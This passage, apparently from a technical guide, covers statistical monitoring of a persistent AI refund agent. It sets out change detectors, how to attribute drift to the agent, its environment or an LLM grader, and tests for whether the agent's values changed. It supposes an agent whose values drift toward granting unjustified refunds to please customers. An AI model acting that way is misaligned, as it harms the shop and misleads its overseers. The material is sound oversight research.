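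The products run over the results from k to the present, t. The alarm goes off when ln Λ reaches h for any k within a recent window. Because the denominator allows for a nuisance change at any date, or none, an environment change alone doesn't tend to raise the score.

The average run length is at least eʰ/2, no matter when the nuisance change occurs. The worst-case delay is at most about h/I, where I is the smallest of the divergences D(g‖f), D(g‖fₙ), D(gₙ‖f) and D(gₙ‖fₙ). Lau and Tay proved that, for long run lengths, no test does better if D(g‖fₙ) is larger than at least one of the other three. This condition means that the critical change must not look too much like the nuisance change.

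The two changes are often hard to tell apart on the live error stream. In the shop's six-month example, the change in the agent alone raised the error rate to 12%, and the change in the environment alone raised it to 13%. With a run length of 10,000, the bound for detecting the agent's change is about 22,000 requests, or 110 days. If each change alone raised the rate to 15%, I would be zero and the test couldn't separate them.

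Running the current agent and the frozen copy on the same tasks and comparing their results in pairs solves this problem. Suppose that normally only the current agent fails on 1% of tasks, only the frozen copy fails on another 1%, and both fail on 9%. A change in the agent raises the share of tasks on which only the current agent fails to 6%. A change in the environment raises the share on which both fail to 14%. Either change brings the live error rate to 15%, but with paired results I is 0.059 and the bound is about 170 pairs, which is less than a day's requests.

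A more obvious method has two stages. The first checks for a change of either kind. If it finds a nuisance change, the second checks only for an additional critical one. A mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. If the agent caused a rise to 15% but the shop blames the courier, 15% becomes the new baseline. The monitor then checks only for a further rise to 20%, so the agent's fault can go undetected.

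Lau and Tay compared their test with the two-stage method and two others on 4,096 simulated series, and theirs had the shortest delay when the run length was long. On recordings of real bearings, the advantage was only one to four measurements, because the vibrations of a failed bearing are so different that every method detects them quickly. The test also requires knowing all four distributions, and an operator rarely knows in advance what results from a changed agent will look like. A version that estimates some of their parameters is slower.

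### Separating a changed grader from a changed product

The method in Li's *Who Drifted* relies on a record that only one cause can affect, and it does not require describing each possible change. Li developed it for products whose output a language model grades.

In the experiments, a cheap model scored every output, and a stronger model, the main grader, scored a random 30%. One set of e-processes, which are running measures of evidence, tested for falling quality in each combination of topic and quality measure. A second set monitored the main grader, using 200 items that Li had set aside and that people had already scored. After every fifth output, the current grader scored one of these items, drawn at random.

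The second set of bets tracks the gap between the grader's score and the human score. The grader doesn't have to agree with people, because the average gap at the start serves as the baseline. Each of the five quality measures has two bets, one that wins if the grader becomes stricter and one that wins if it becomes more lenient. An alarm goes off when any of the ten bets has turned $1 into $100, which limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to 10%.

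A worse product can't affect this record. The items and the human scores stay the same, so only a change in the grader can change the gap. If only the product changes, the probability of wrongly blaming the grader is at most 10%. The probability of wrongly blaming the product when only the grader changes has no such limit, because a changed grader also alters the product's scores and can set off the product's monitor.

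To deal with this, the rule uses a guard window of W outputs. It blames the grader if the grader's monitor raises an alarm before the product's monitor does, or no more than W outputs after it. It blames the product only if W outputs have passed since the product's alarm without an alarm from the grader's monitor. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". A changed grader therefore leads to misattribution only if

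τ(product) + W < τ(grader),

where τ is the time of each alarm. A wider window makes this less likely, as does checking the grader more often.

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers and 1,498 summaries, with 60 runs per test. Each run used a stream of 1,200 outputs, with the change after output 300. In one test, the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a real version change that raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the assistant answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs, and never attributed it to the product. The paper doesn't explain why another of its tables lists a 97% detection rate for the same setting. On the summaries, the method detected the change in 50 runs and missed it in the other ten. With only 50 human-scored items, used after every 20th output, it detected the change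 in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The version change is a weak test of attribution, however. The product's monitor reacts only to falling scores, and the new grader gave higher ones, so the rule had little opportunity to blame the product. Li therefore also made the grader stricter, in one case by artificially lowering its scores by 0.25 and in another by telling the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how often the rule wrongly blamed the product:

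| Change in the grader | Human-scored items | Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially lower scores | 200, every 5th output | 50 | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Artificially lower scores | 50, every 20th output | 50 | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 200, every 5th output | 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions | 200, every 5th output | 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
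| Stricter instructions | 200, every 5th output | 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the stricter instructions and a guard window of 300, the rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. On the summaries, it did so in all 120. (The abstract gives 240 of 240, but the results table contains 120 runs.) The instructions lowered scores more on the summaries, which made the change in the grader faster to detect.

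In half of these 120 runs, the product had also become worse. Li counts "grader" as the correct verdict in those runs too, because a changed grader makes the product's alarm unreliable. The 110 correct verdicts therefore show that the grader changed, but not whether the product did.

With only 50 human-scored items, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader changes to the product because the product monitor raised its alarm about 300 outputs before the grader check did. A more sensitive product monitor makes this error more common. As the monitor received more scores from the main grader, the share of grader changes attributed to the product rose from 3% to 33%. An operator who improves the product monitor therefore also has to speed up the grader check or accept a wider guard window.

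When only the product had changed, the rule attributed the change to the product in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers, attributed it to the grader in 2 and missed it in 17. On summaries, it attributed the change to the product in 56 runs, attributed it to the grader in 2 and missed it in 2. A rolling z-test (the repeated 5% test on recent results) applied to the grader raised false alarms on 75% of the assistant-answer streams without a change and 67% of the summary streams without one. In 16 of the 60 assistant-answer runs with a change, the test raised its alarm before the change occurred.

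### Applying the design to agents

Li tested graders, not persistent agents, so applying the design to agents is an inference. The shop's fixed test tasks, frozen copy and grader check use similar reasoning, since each excludes at least one possible cause. But if the same grader marks the test tasks and the frozen copy's results, a change in the grader can affect all three records.

The argument is weaker for agents. Li could calculate the grader's baseline exactly, but the shop has to estimate its agent's error rate on the test tasks. A change in the environment can also affect results on the test tasks indirectly, if the agent learns something new from it. And if the agent and the frozen copy use the same rented model, a provider update can change both.

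The guard window also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the experiments. Under a lifetime limit, widening the window can't raise the probability of falsely blaming the grader above 10%. But an agent that runs for years is more likely to have monitors with a limit on the average run length. If each of the three records averages one false alarm in 50 days, the chance of at least one in a given five-day window is about 26%. At one false alarm a year per record, the chance is about 4%. Records used to assign a cause therefore need a stricter limit than the live stream.

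The operator also has to close old alarms, because Li's rule lets any earlier alarm about the grader explain a later one about the product. This is reasonable in a stream of 1,200 outputs, but not months after someone has repaired the grader.

### Reading three records together

The following table applies when the live stream has raised an alarm and the same grader marks the live results, the test tasks and the frozen copy's results. "No" means that a record raised no alarm by the end of the guard window. Until the window ends, the cause is undetermined unless the alarms already raised are enough to identify it.

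| Fixed test tasks | Frozen copy | Grader check | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Undetermined. The live alarm may be false, the change may be too small for these records, or it may appear only when the new agent works on new tasks. |
| Alarm | No | No | The agent changed. |
| No | Alarm | No | The environment changed. |
| Alarm | Alarm | No | The agent and the environment both changed, unless the provider altered the model behind both agents. |
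| No | No | Alarm | The grader changed. The agent and the environment are undetermined, because a more lenient grader can hide a real decline. |
| Alarm | No | Alarm | The grader changed. The agent probably did too, since a generally stricter grader should also have affected the frozen copy. |
| No | Alarm | Alarm | The grader changed. The environment probably did too, since a generally stricter grader should also have affected the test tasks. |
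| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | The grader changed, which may explain everything. The agent and the environment are undetermined. |

These readings assume that each record could show the change. If no test task includes a split refund, the tests won't show that the agent has forgotten how to handle one. Finding that the agent changed also doesn't establish which of its skills, knowledge, settings or values changed.

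The operator can often resolve the ambiguous rows with one more comparison. If none of the three records has raised an alarm, the operator can run the current agent and the frozen copy on the same recent tasks. In the gift-card example, the current agent would do worse than the copy. If the test tasks and the frozen copy have both raised alarms, running the copy on the test tasks shows whether the provider's model or the measurement setup has changed.

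After a grader alarm, the operator can have the current grader mark both recent outputs and stored outputs from before the change, so that the change in grader no longer explains a difference between them. Comparing the agent's old and new outputs on the fixed test tasks then tests whether the agent changed, and comparing the frozen copy's old and new outputs tests whether the environment changed. If the current grader can't recognise the errors in question, this method fails, and the only reliable check is a sample graded by people.

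### A cause named too early

On Sunday night, the shop's agent tidies its memory. Early on Monday, the provider of the grading model updates it without notice, and it starts marking short but correct answers as wrong. The error rate it reports across everything it marks rises from 10% to 15%. On human-labelled items, it now disagrees with the human labels 7% of the time, up from 2%.

The shop has set each monitor to average one false alarm in 50 days. By Siegmund's approximation, the average delays are:

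| Record | Results a day | Results until the alarm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live stream | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Grader check | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Fixed test tasks | 40 | 190 | 4.7 |
| Frozen copy | 40 | 190 | 4.7 |

The live alarm goes off around midday on Tuesday. The engineer on duty sees no alarm in the other records, learns that the agent rewrote its memory on Sunday, and restores last week's version. The measured error rate stays at 15% because the grader is still too strict, and the agent has lost everything it learned since that version was saved.

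The grader check raised no alarm because it covered only 30 items and found about two disagreements, where one or none would be normal. The test tasks produced about nine errors in 60 runs instead of six. Neither result is much evidence about the cause. Waiting for these records at their usual pace would take the shop almost five days on average, and often longer, because delays vary widely.

The shop can save most of that time by running the records in bulk once the live alarm goes off. Warner and Fellouris mention a similar two-stage procedure that starts a separate test for the cause after detection. The shop has the grader mark 200 human-labelled items in one batch and counts ten or more disagreements with the human labels as an alarm. This would happen less than 1% of the time with the old grader and about 90% of the time with the new one. The grader disagrees with the labels on 14 items,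 which counts as an alarm.

The engineer also runs the current agent on 400 fixed test tasks, which costs $40, and the frozen copy on 400 recent requests. The grader marks about 15% of each set as wrong. All three records now show a change, so the shop knows that the grader changed but can't yet rule out that the agent or the environment changed too.

The shop runs the new grader on 400 of the agent's stored outputs on the test tasks from the month before. The new grader marks 60 of them as wrong, the same share as in this week's outputs, while the old one had marked 40. Old outputs from the frozen copy give the same result. The new grader accounts for the whole measured rise, although samples of this size could miss a real change of two or three points. The shop goes back to the old grader, and the agent keeps its memory.

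## Monitoring when conditions always change and the agent keeps learning

The limits on false alarms described so far assume that normal operation looks the same from month to month, which is rarely true for a persistent agent. The usual error rate varies with the seasons, errors cluster, and the agent's own learning changes the results that the monitor relies on. All three can cause false alarms, and learning can also hide a real change.

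### A baseline that moves

Suppose the shop's error rate is 8% in the quiet half of the year and 12% in the busy half, for an average of 10%. The operator sets the CUSUM's baseline to 10% and picks a threshold of about 4.6, which should give one false alarm every 50 days. In the busy half, the alarm goes off about every six days, although the agent is working as it does every busy season. In the quiet half, a real rise from 8% to 10% takes about 50 days to detect.

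The operator can instead compare each result with the rate expected for that time of year. To do this, the operator must know the seasonal pattern, and a year of data contains only one December. If errors rose last December, the cause may have been the holiday rush or a courier's outage that won't recur. A fault that recurs every year becomes part of the baseline. The agent has also learned since then, so last year's pattern partly reflects an older version of it.

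Estimating the pattern as results arrive prevents only some false alarms. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, study monitors for forecasting models. In one simulation, the typical size of the random errors cycled regularly between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average, and nothing else changed. A monitor that assumed a constant size raised a false alarm in all 60 runs. When the system kept re-estimating the size, 23 to 25 of the runs still had a false alarm, because the estimate lagged behind the cycle.

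The season often matters mainly because it changes the mix of requests. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore monitors a yes/no classifier separately on cases where the right answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no". In the shop, this means tracking the share of justified refund claims the agent grants and the share of unjustified ones it refuses. Neither share depends on how many claims are justified. In simulations with 144 settings, a change in the mix caused no additional false alarms on average with this method. With the standard detector DDM, which used the overall error rate, such a change raised the false alarm probability by up to 70 percentage points when the classifier was better at one kind of case than the other.

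The drawback is that each monitor has less data. When the classifier's accuracy on "yes" cases fell by 20 percentage points, the method detected the drop 85% of the time with about 250 "yes" cases after the change, but only 19% of the time with about 25.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the baseline automatically when the inputs change. It extends the conformal test martingale, a betting method that needs no known error rate. The martingale scores how unusual each result's error is and computes the share of earlier scores that are higher. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and no gambler can expect to profit by betting on it. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm.

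WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. Ignoring ties, the share becomes

p = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{vᵢ > v},

where v is the new score, vᵢ are the earlier ones, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the shop scores each result by how many dollars the refund was off, and has stored 80 simple requests and 20 returns. Ten of each had a larger error than the new result, so without weights p is 20%. If returns now make up half of all requests, the weighted share is 0.5 × 10/80 + 0.5 × 10/20, or 31%. The same error counts as less unusual because large errors are more common among returns.

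A second gambler bets only on the inputs, and the weighting starts when that gambler's wealth indicates a shift. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If somewhat more young adults arrive, the weights correct for the shift and no alarm goes off. If the patients are much older than any in the stored data, the weights can't compensate and the alarm goes off. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, errors rise while ages stay the same, and WATCH attributes the alarm to a change in the right answers. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, but the team has since added it.

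This attribution works for a fixed model. But an agent that has lost its refund routine also makes more errors on unchanged inputs, and WATCH would wrongly report that the right answers had changed. The shop could use WATCH on the frozen copy's results instead.

### Errors that come in clusters

Even with a constant error rate, the results may not be independent. Suppose 10% of the shop's results are wrong overall, but each outage affects several requests in a row, so a wrong result is followed by another wrong one 55% of the time. The CUSUM's average run length then falls from 10,000 requests to about 800, which is four days of requests.

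Raising the threshold from 4.6 to about 10.9 restores the run length, but detecting a rise to 15% then takes about 700 requests (three and a half days) rather than 300. The shop could instead use only every fifth result, which removes nearly all of this dependence. At the same rate of false alarms, detection would take 4.7 days, because skipping results discards information, but the operator would need to know only how long the dependence lasts, not its exact form.

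Prati and de Faria calculate how much information dependence removes from an average that gradually forgets old results. It divides the effective number of results by

κ = 1 + 2 Σ αᵈ ρ(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …,

where ρ(d) is the correlation between results d steps apart and α is the share of its weight that a result keeps at each step. With α = 0.98, the average is normally as precise as one based on 99 independent results. For a classifier's errors on records from an electricity market, κ was 8.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 11 results. On records of flight delays it was 1.04, so dependence hardly mattered.

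The correlation between neighbouring results is a poor guide to κ, because weak correlations that last for hundreds of steps add up. For one of the sequences that their detector uses on the electricity data, a formula based on neighbours alone gave 5.3, while the full calculation gave 20.8.

Prati and de Faria also tested the effect of ignoring dependence. They froze a classifier and set each detector's threshold on shuffled data so that 5% of runs without a change would raise an alarm. When they kept the electricity and airline cases in their natural order within each class, 68% to 99% of runs without an added fault raised an alarm. Setting the thresholds on data in natural order removed these alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the faults the team added by scrambling the classifier's most important inputs.

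Correcting the detector for κ gave a compromise:

| Data | Correction for dependence | Alarm without an added fault | Alarm after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | 99% | 91–97% |
| Electricity | Yes | 22–25% | 9–29% |
| Airlines | No | 73–78% | 91–95% |
| Airlines | Yes | 45–51% | 60–81% |

The high detection rates without the correction mean little, since the detector also raised an alarm in most runs without a fault. The corrected figures use κ from the whole record, which an operator doesn't have when monitoring starts. When κ was estimated from the first 600 results, the estimate didn't include the long-lasting correlations, and the detector still raised an alarm in 56% to 74% of runs without a fault.

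Some of these alarms may have been right. Electricity markets and air traffic do change, and a frozen classifier can get worse even when nobody has scrambled its inputs. The experiment can't distinguish such changes from the effects of dependence alone. An operator who calibrates on data in its natural order treats all past movement as normal, so the monitor then misses any new fault of similar size. Calibration can't determine how much movement is acceptable, which is a business decision.

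### A monitor that shares its data with the learner

A persistent agent often learns from the same grades that its monitor uses. Han and colleagues tested this arrangement, which they call self-monitored adaptation, on three frozen forecasting models that predict the next 96 values of a series such as road traffic or electricity use. A small filter corrects the forecasts and learns from each outcome. A conformal test martingale monitors the filter's errors and is set to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. An alarm makes the filter adapt differently for 50 steps. On five public datasets with no added faults, all 135 runs of the three monitored versions raised at least one alarm.

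Part of the cause is that the forecasts overlap. The system makes a new one at every step, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. A shop that calculates a 30-day complaint rate every morning has the same problem, because each figure shares 29 days with the one before. One bad day raises 30 figures in a row, and the gambler wins on each as if it were independent evidence.

Han and colleagues prove that such scores aren't exchangeable. Every pair of exchangeable scores is related in the same way, but scores 1 and 2 share nearly all their outcomes, while scores 1 and 97 share none and are independent. Under the proof's assumptions, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96.

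A simulation isolated the effect of consecutive forecasts sharing outcomes. Nothing changed in any of the 60 runs, and the monitor was given the true size of the random errors. When every forecast had its own fresh outcomes, 2 or 3 runs raised a false alarm, in line with the expected maximum of 3. When consecutive forecasts shared outcomes, 58 or 59 runs did. With the filter learning, false alarms occurred in 1 or 2 runs with fresh outcomes and 54 or 55 with shared outcomes.

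Learning can also cause false alarms without any overlap. In another simulation, the filter started with a poor estimate of the noise, and the monitored score rose from about 90 to 96 as the estimate improved. The monitor treated this rise as drift in all 60 runs, raising 33 to 42 alarms in each. When the noise estimate was held fixed, only 1 to 3 runs raised an alarm. Letting the filter learn for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before monitoring began removed all the alarms. A shop that installs a new agent should likewise wait until the agent's early learning has levelled off before setting a baseline.

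On the real data, though, neither cause was needed to set off alarms. With the noise estimate held fixed, the monitor still raised alarms in all 45 runs. With no filter, the frozen models' errors set it off in either 45 or 39 of the 45 runs, depending on how they were scaled. Most of the dependence was already in the forecast errors, and overlap and learning added to it.

Switching to an e-detector, which limits only the average run length, didn't solve the problem. Han and colleagues built e-detectors from the same bets and replayed 405 saved runs without added faults. The e-detectors raised alarms in all 405, even with a threshold of 100,000. With a threshold of 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms. An e-detector's guarantee also requires fair bets. Here the dependence made the bets profitable from the start, so changing how the monitor combined them couldn't help.

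Other remedies had limited success. A CUSUM calibrated for dependence raised alarms in 144 of 180 runs, compared with all 180 when calibrated for independent data. Its typical first alarm came after about 5,100 steps instead of 167. Calibrating by resampling blocks of past data was unreliable. With blocks of 500 from a record of 6,000 results, the monitor raised false alarms in 62% of runs even on independent data. A record that size contains only 12 separate blocks, too few to show how extreme normal results can be.

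WATCH raised an alarm in all 180 runs, and in 141 of them it did so before its weighting could take effect. On three of the five datasets, the inputs soon differed so much from the stored ones that the weighting relied on the equivalent of about one earlier case. Han and colleagues chose the input features and other settings themselves, so a different configuration might do better. But although weighting corrects for a changed mix of inputs, it doesn't make dependent errors independent.

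Spacing out the observations worked best against false alarms. When forecasts are 96 steps apart, no two share an outcome, and the guarantee holds again in the simulation where the monitor knew the true noise. Spacing does not establish the guarantee for a learning filter, because the filter's state still carries information from earlier outcomes. On the real data, a monitor that used every 96th score raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 runs instead of all 45. Most of this improvement came from testing less often, since alarms per score fell by only 17% to 42%. After a lasting change, the median wait for an alarm ranged from 640 to more than 8,000 steps.

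A monitor that raises few alarms may also miss real changes. One way of betting produced alarms in only 5 of 90 runs, close to the 4.5 that the limit allows. But the gambler had lost so much on ordinary results that a real change could hardly have triggered an alarm within the next 960 steps. Before relying on a monitor that raises few alarms, the operator should add a known fault to stored data and check that the alarm goes off.

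### How learning hides a lasting change

Suppose the courier redesigns its tracking page and the shop's error rate jumps from 10% to 15%. After a day, the agent learns to ask customers for the missing details, and the rate returns to 10%. That day adds about 2.4 to the CUSUM on average, roughly half the alarm threshold. The sum then falls back, so the live monitor will probably never report the change, even though the new page is still in place. The frozen copy still looks for the details on the page, so its error rate stays at 15%.

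Han and colleagues observed the same pattern after adding a lasting shift of about one standard deviation to the outcomes. On four of the five datasets, the learning filter's score rose to between 1.6 and 5.5 times its usual level over the first 96 steps, then fell to between 0.2 and 1.2 times its usual level over the next 96. The frozen models' errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps.

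The team then ran an e-detector on every 96th score, with an alarm threshold of 400. Within 960 steps of the change, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it used the frozen model's errors and in none when it used the learning filter's. It also raised no alarms over the same period in the 45 runs without the change. A live version that continued to the end of the data raised an alarm after the change in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 8 of 45 runs without a change. Because the errors are dependent, there is no formal guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

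The right response to an alarm depended on what had caused the shift. Han and colleagues had the system switch to the frozen model for 480 steps after each alarm. When the feedback was temporarily corrupted, switching reduced the error to about 0.7 times that of the unprotected filter. When the shift was real and lasting, switching raised the error to 2.0 times that of the filter if outcomes arrived late, and to 6.7 times if they arrived immediately. Both kinds of shift set off the same alarm. In the shop, a batch of wrong grades could likewise look the same as a new return rule, but the agent should learn only the new rule. The operator therefore needs to check the grader before deciding whether to stop the agent from learning.

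### When the agent changes its own environment

The frozen copy separates changes in the agent from changes in its environment only at the moment of measurement. Over months, the live agent also affects who contacts the shop and what they ask for. If it grants doubtful refunds, more people may try to claim them. If it handles returns badly, customers who return things may shop elsewhere.

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, describes this as a loop:

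θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, uₜ, ηₜ).

Here θₜ is the state of the environment, uₜ is the learner's action and ηₜ stands for outside influences. One example is a recommender system that learns from users' responses while its recommendations change what those users like. Zaichyk splits the drift at each step into an outside part, dₜ, and a part driven by feedback from the learner's actions, fₜ. The total over T steps is

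C = Σ (dₜ + a·fₜ),

where a is a fixed weight. Both parts use the same scale, the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are in terms of how easily data could tell them apart.

The split affects how well past performance predicts the next step. Zaichyk proves that, under regularity conditions, the expected gap between the two is at most of the order of

1/√T + C/T.

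The first term comes from sampling and shrinks with more data. The second is the average drift per step, which stays the same however long the monitor runs if the environment keeps changing at the same pace. A learner that adjusts to every brief fluctuation can keep this term large through its own actions. Zaichyk also shows that effects of this size on the next step may be impossible to identify from the performance stream alone. The shop's operator therefore can't expect to learn from the grades how much the agent is changing its own environment.

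Feedback can even make a worse agent look better. Suppose returns make up a fifth of the shop's requests, and the agent gets 30% of returns and 5% of other requests wrong. Its error rate on returns then rises to 45%, and half of the customers with returns go elsewhere:

| Record | Before | After the agent gets worse | After the customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live stream | 10% | 13% | 9.4% |
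| Frozen copy on live tasks | 10% | 10% | 7.8% |
| Fixed test tasks | 10% | 13% | 13% |

In the last column, the live error rate is lower than at the start, although the agent is now worse at handling returns. The frozen copy's rate has also fallen, which shows that the current tasks are easier but not that the agent made them easier by driving customers away. Comparing the agent with its frozen copy on the same live tasks gives a difference of only 1.7 points, because many of the requests that would expose the fault no longer arrive. The difference on the fixed test tasks is still the full 3 points, because those tasks stay the same when customers leave.

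The frozen copy's performance therefore depends on an environment that the live agent helped to create. To find out what that environment would have been like without the live agent, the shop needs customers whom the live agent has never served. It could randomly assign a fifth of its customers to the frozen copy for several months. Randomly assigning individual requests wouldn't be enough, because the same customer would deal with both agents and might leave because of either.

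The shop then runs the frozen copy on new requests from both groups. A new courier or a holiday rush affects both groups, so a difference between them comes from how the two agents treated their customers. In the example, the copy's error rate would be 10% on requests from its own customers and 7.8% on requests from the live agent's customers, so feedback accounts for 2.2 points. The shop needs about 3,000 independent requests from each group for that difference to equal three standard errors. The copy's customers send 40 requests a day, so this takes 75 days, during which a fifth of the customers get an outdated agent.

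Even this comparison misses some feedback. If customers share tips online about how to get a refund, the live agent's leniency also changes what the copy's customers ask for. Both groups' requests then change together, and the shop would mistake part of the agent's influence for an outside change. Rolling the agent back may not undo its effect on customers, since those who have left may not return and those who have learned to ask for doubtful refunds may keep asking.

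## Telling changed values from changed skill, knowledge or incentives

Suppose the shop has ruled out the environment and the grader, so the agent itself has changed. Six months ago, it granted 6% of the refund demands from customers who were owed nothing. Now it grants 21%. Its values may have drifted, so that it ranks pleasing a customer above settling a claim correctly. The same refunds would also result if it had lost skill at checking claims, picked up a false belief about the rules, or received new incentives, such as a prompt that praises high ratings.

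### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't decide between such explanations. They describe an agent as a pair. A reward function R scores every action in every situation and represents the agent's values. A planner p represents everything else, including skill, knowledge and bias, and turns the reward function into a policy:

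p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences, but the proof doesn't require the agent to be human.

Their paper lists three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. For the shop, the first is that the agent values nothing and grants refunds by reflex. The second is that the agent gets a reward of 1 for exactly the actions it takes and 0 for all others, and always takes the best-rewarded action. The third reverses the signs, so the agent dislikes what it does and always takes the worst-rewarded action.

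A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out such absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. All three absurd explanations come close to the minimum length, because they add almost nothing to a description of the policy itself. Any sensible explanation also has an exact opposite of about the same length. These results require a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define precisely. The further claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture with only qualitative support.

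More data doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, because they often agree about each other's motives.

A monitor has an easier task, since it only has to show whether values have changed. The argument still applies, because a new planner with the old reward function can explain any new policy. But if the planner has stayed the same, a new policy requires a new reward function. To show value drift, the operator therefore has to rule out changes in skill or knowledge that would explain the behaviour. Frozen weights make such changes less plausible but don't prevent them, because the agent's memory holds facts and routines as well as anything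 that resembles a preference.

### Watching the agent under different conditions

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, usually assumes that the planner is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, λ. Its probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q adds the immediate reward to the value of what the agent expects to follow. Even then, many reward functions fit one policy. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward function

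f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

leads to exactly the policy π. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future. In a maze with 25 cells and four moves, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 75 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so 25 numbers remain free.

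The ambiguity arises because behaviour depends on both immediate rewards and expected later ones. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent grants a doubtful refund 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so granting is worth 1 more to the agent than refusing. The agent may value the customer's pleasure now, or the purchases that a pleased customer makes later. To find out which, the shop can show it the same case with a customer who is about to close their account. If the agent still grants the refund 73% of the time, it values the pleasure, but if the rate falls to 50%, it values the later purchases.

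Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two sets of observations with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or different values of γ. If the two settings differ enough, either the policies determine the reward function up to a constant, or no single reward function fits both. The second outcome is the useful one for monitoring, because if no single reward function fits the agent's behaviour both before and after some date, its values have changed, provided the assumptions about its planning hold.

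*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an observer can choose the environments, the number needed to infer an agent's rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents with a common reward function, and to pairs of agents that differ only in how much they care about the future. When two environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

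The assumptions are hard to meet in the shop. If the agent becomes twice as random, the 73% falls to 62%, and an observer who still sets λ to 1 will conclude that it cares half as much about the refund. If the agent wrongly believes that departing customers often come back, the observer will mistake that belief for a value. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection concerns both cases, and observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove it.

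### The revealed-preference test

Economists can test whether one stable ranking could explain a series of choices made under known prices and budgets, without needing a formula for the agent's reward. If the agent chose A when it could have afforded B, it ranks A at least as high as B. If B also cost less than A, the agent ranks A strictly higher, assuming more is always better, because it could have bought B and something extra.

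Afriat's theorem, as Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, present it, makes the check exact. A stable ranking can explain the data if and only if the choices contain no contradictory cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C strictly above A. Equivalently, there must be a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each choice xₜ such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

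for every pair of observations s and t. Here pₜ stands for the prices, and λₜ for the value of an extra unit of budget. A standard linear program can find such numbers or show that none exist.

For example, suppose the shop's agent has a daily allowance that it can spend on double-checking refunds and on sending follow-up messages. The bundle (2, 2) means 200 double-checks and 200 messages. Prices are in cents, and the table gives costs in dollars:

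| Prices | Cost of (2, 2) | Cost of (4, 0.5) | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6.00 | 5.00 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 1) | 6.00 | 8.50 | (4, 0.5) |

The agent chose (2, 2) on the first day, although (4, 0.5) was cheaper, and (4, 0.5) on the second, although (2, 2) was cheaper. Each day it ranked the option it chose above the cheaper one, so no stable ranking explains both choices. It bought twice as many double-checks after their price had doubled, which would make sense if it had come to care more about accuracy.

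An agent that always spends its whole allowance can contradict itself only if prices change. With fixed prices, a bundle from a day with a larger allowance is out of reach on a day with a smaller one, and two bundles that cost the same may rank equally. The agent could therefore switch from buying only double-checks to buying only messages and still pass. The test needs changes in the environment to detect inconsistent choices, although such changes make an error stream harder to interpret.

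Passing the test with few observations is weak evidence that the agent's values are stable. Suppose the allowance is $6 a day and an agent with no stable ranking picks a random point on its budget line each day. With one day at each of the two sets of prices, the agent fails the test only 11% of the time. The failure rate rises to 75% with five days at each set of prices and 97% with ten.

Failing the test doesn't prove a change either, because mistakes can look like changed preferences. Suppose the agent always wants equal numbers of double-checks and messages, so (2, 2) is its best choice at both sets of prices. Through small errors, it buys (1.8, 2.1) on the first day and (2.1, 1.8) on the second. Each bundle costs $6.00 on the day it was bought and would have cost $5.70 on the other day, so the agent fails. The size of the contradiction helps distinguish mistakes from changed preferences.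 An agent with a stable ranking could have made these two choices by wasting slightly more than 5% of its allowance on one day. To make the choices in the table, an agent with a stable ranking would have had to waste more than a sixth of its allowance on the first day, or an even larger share on the second.
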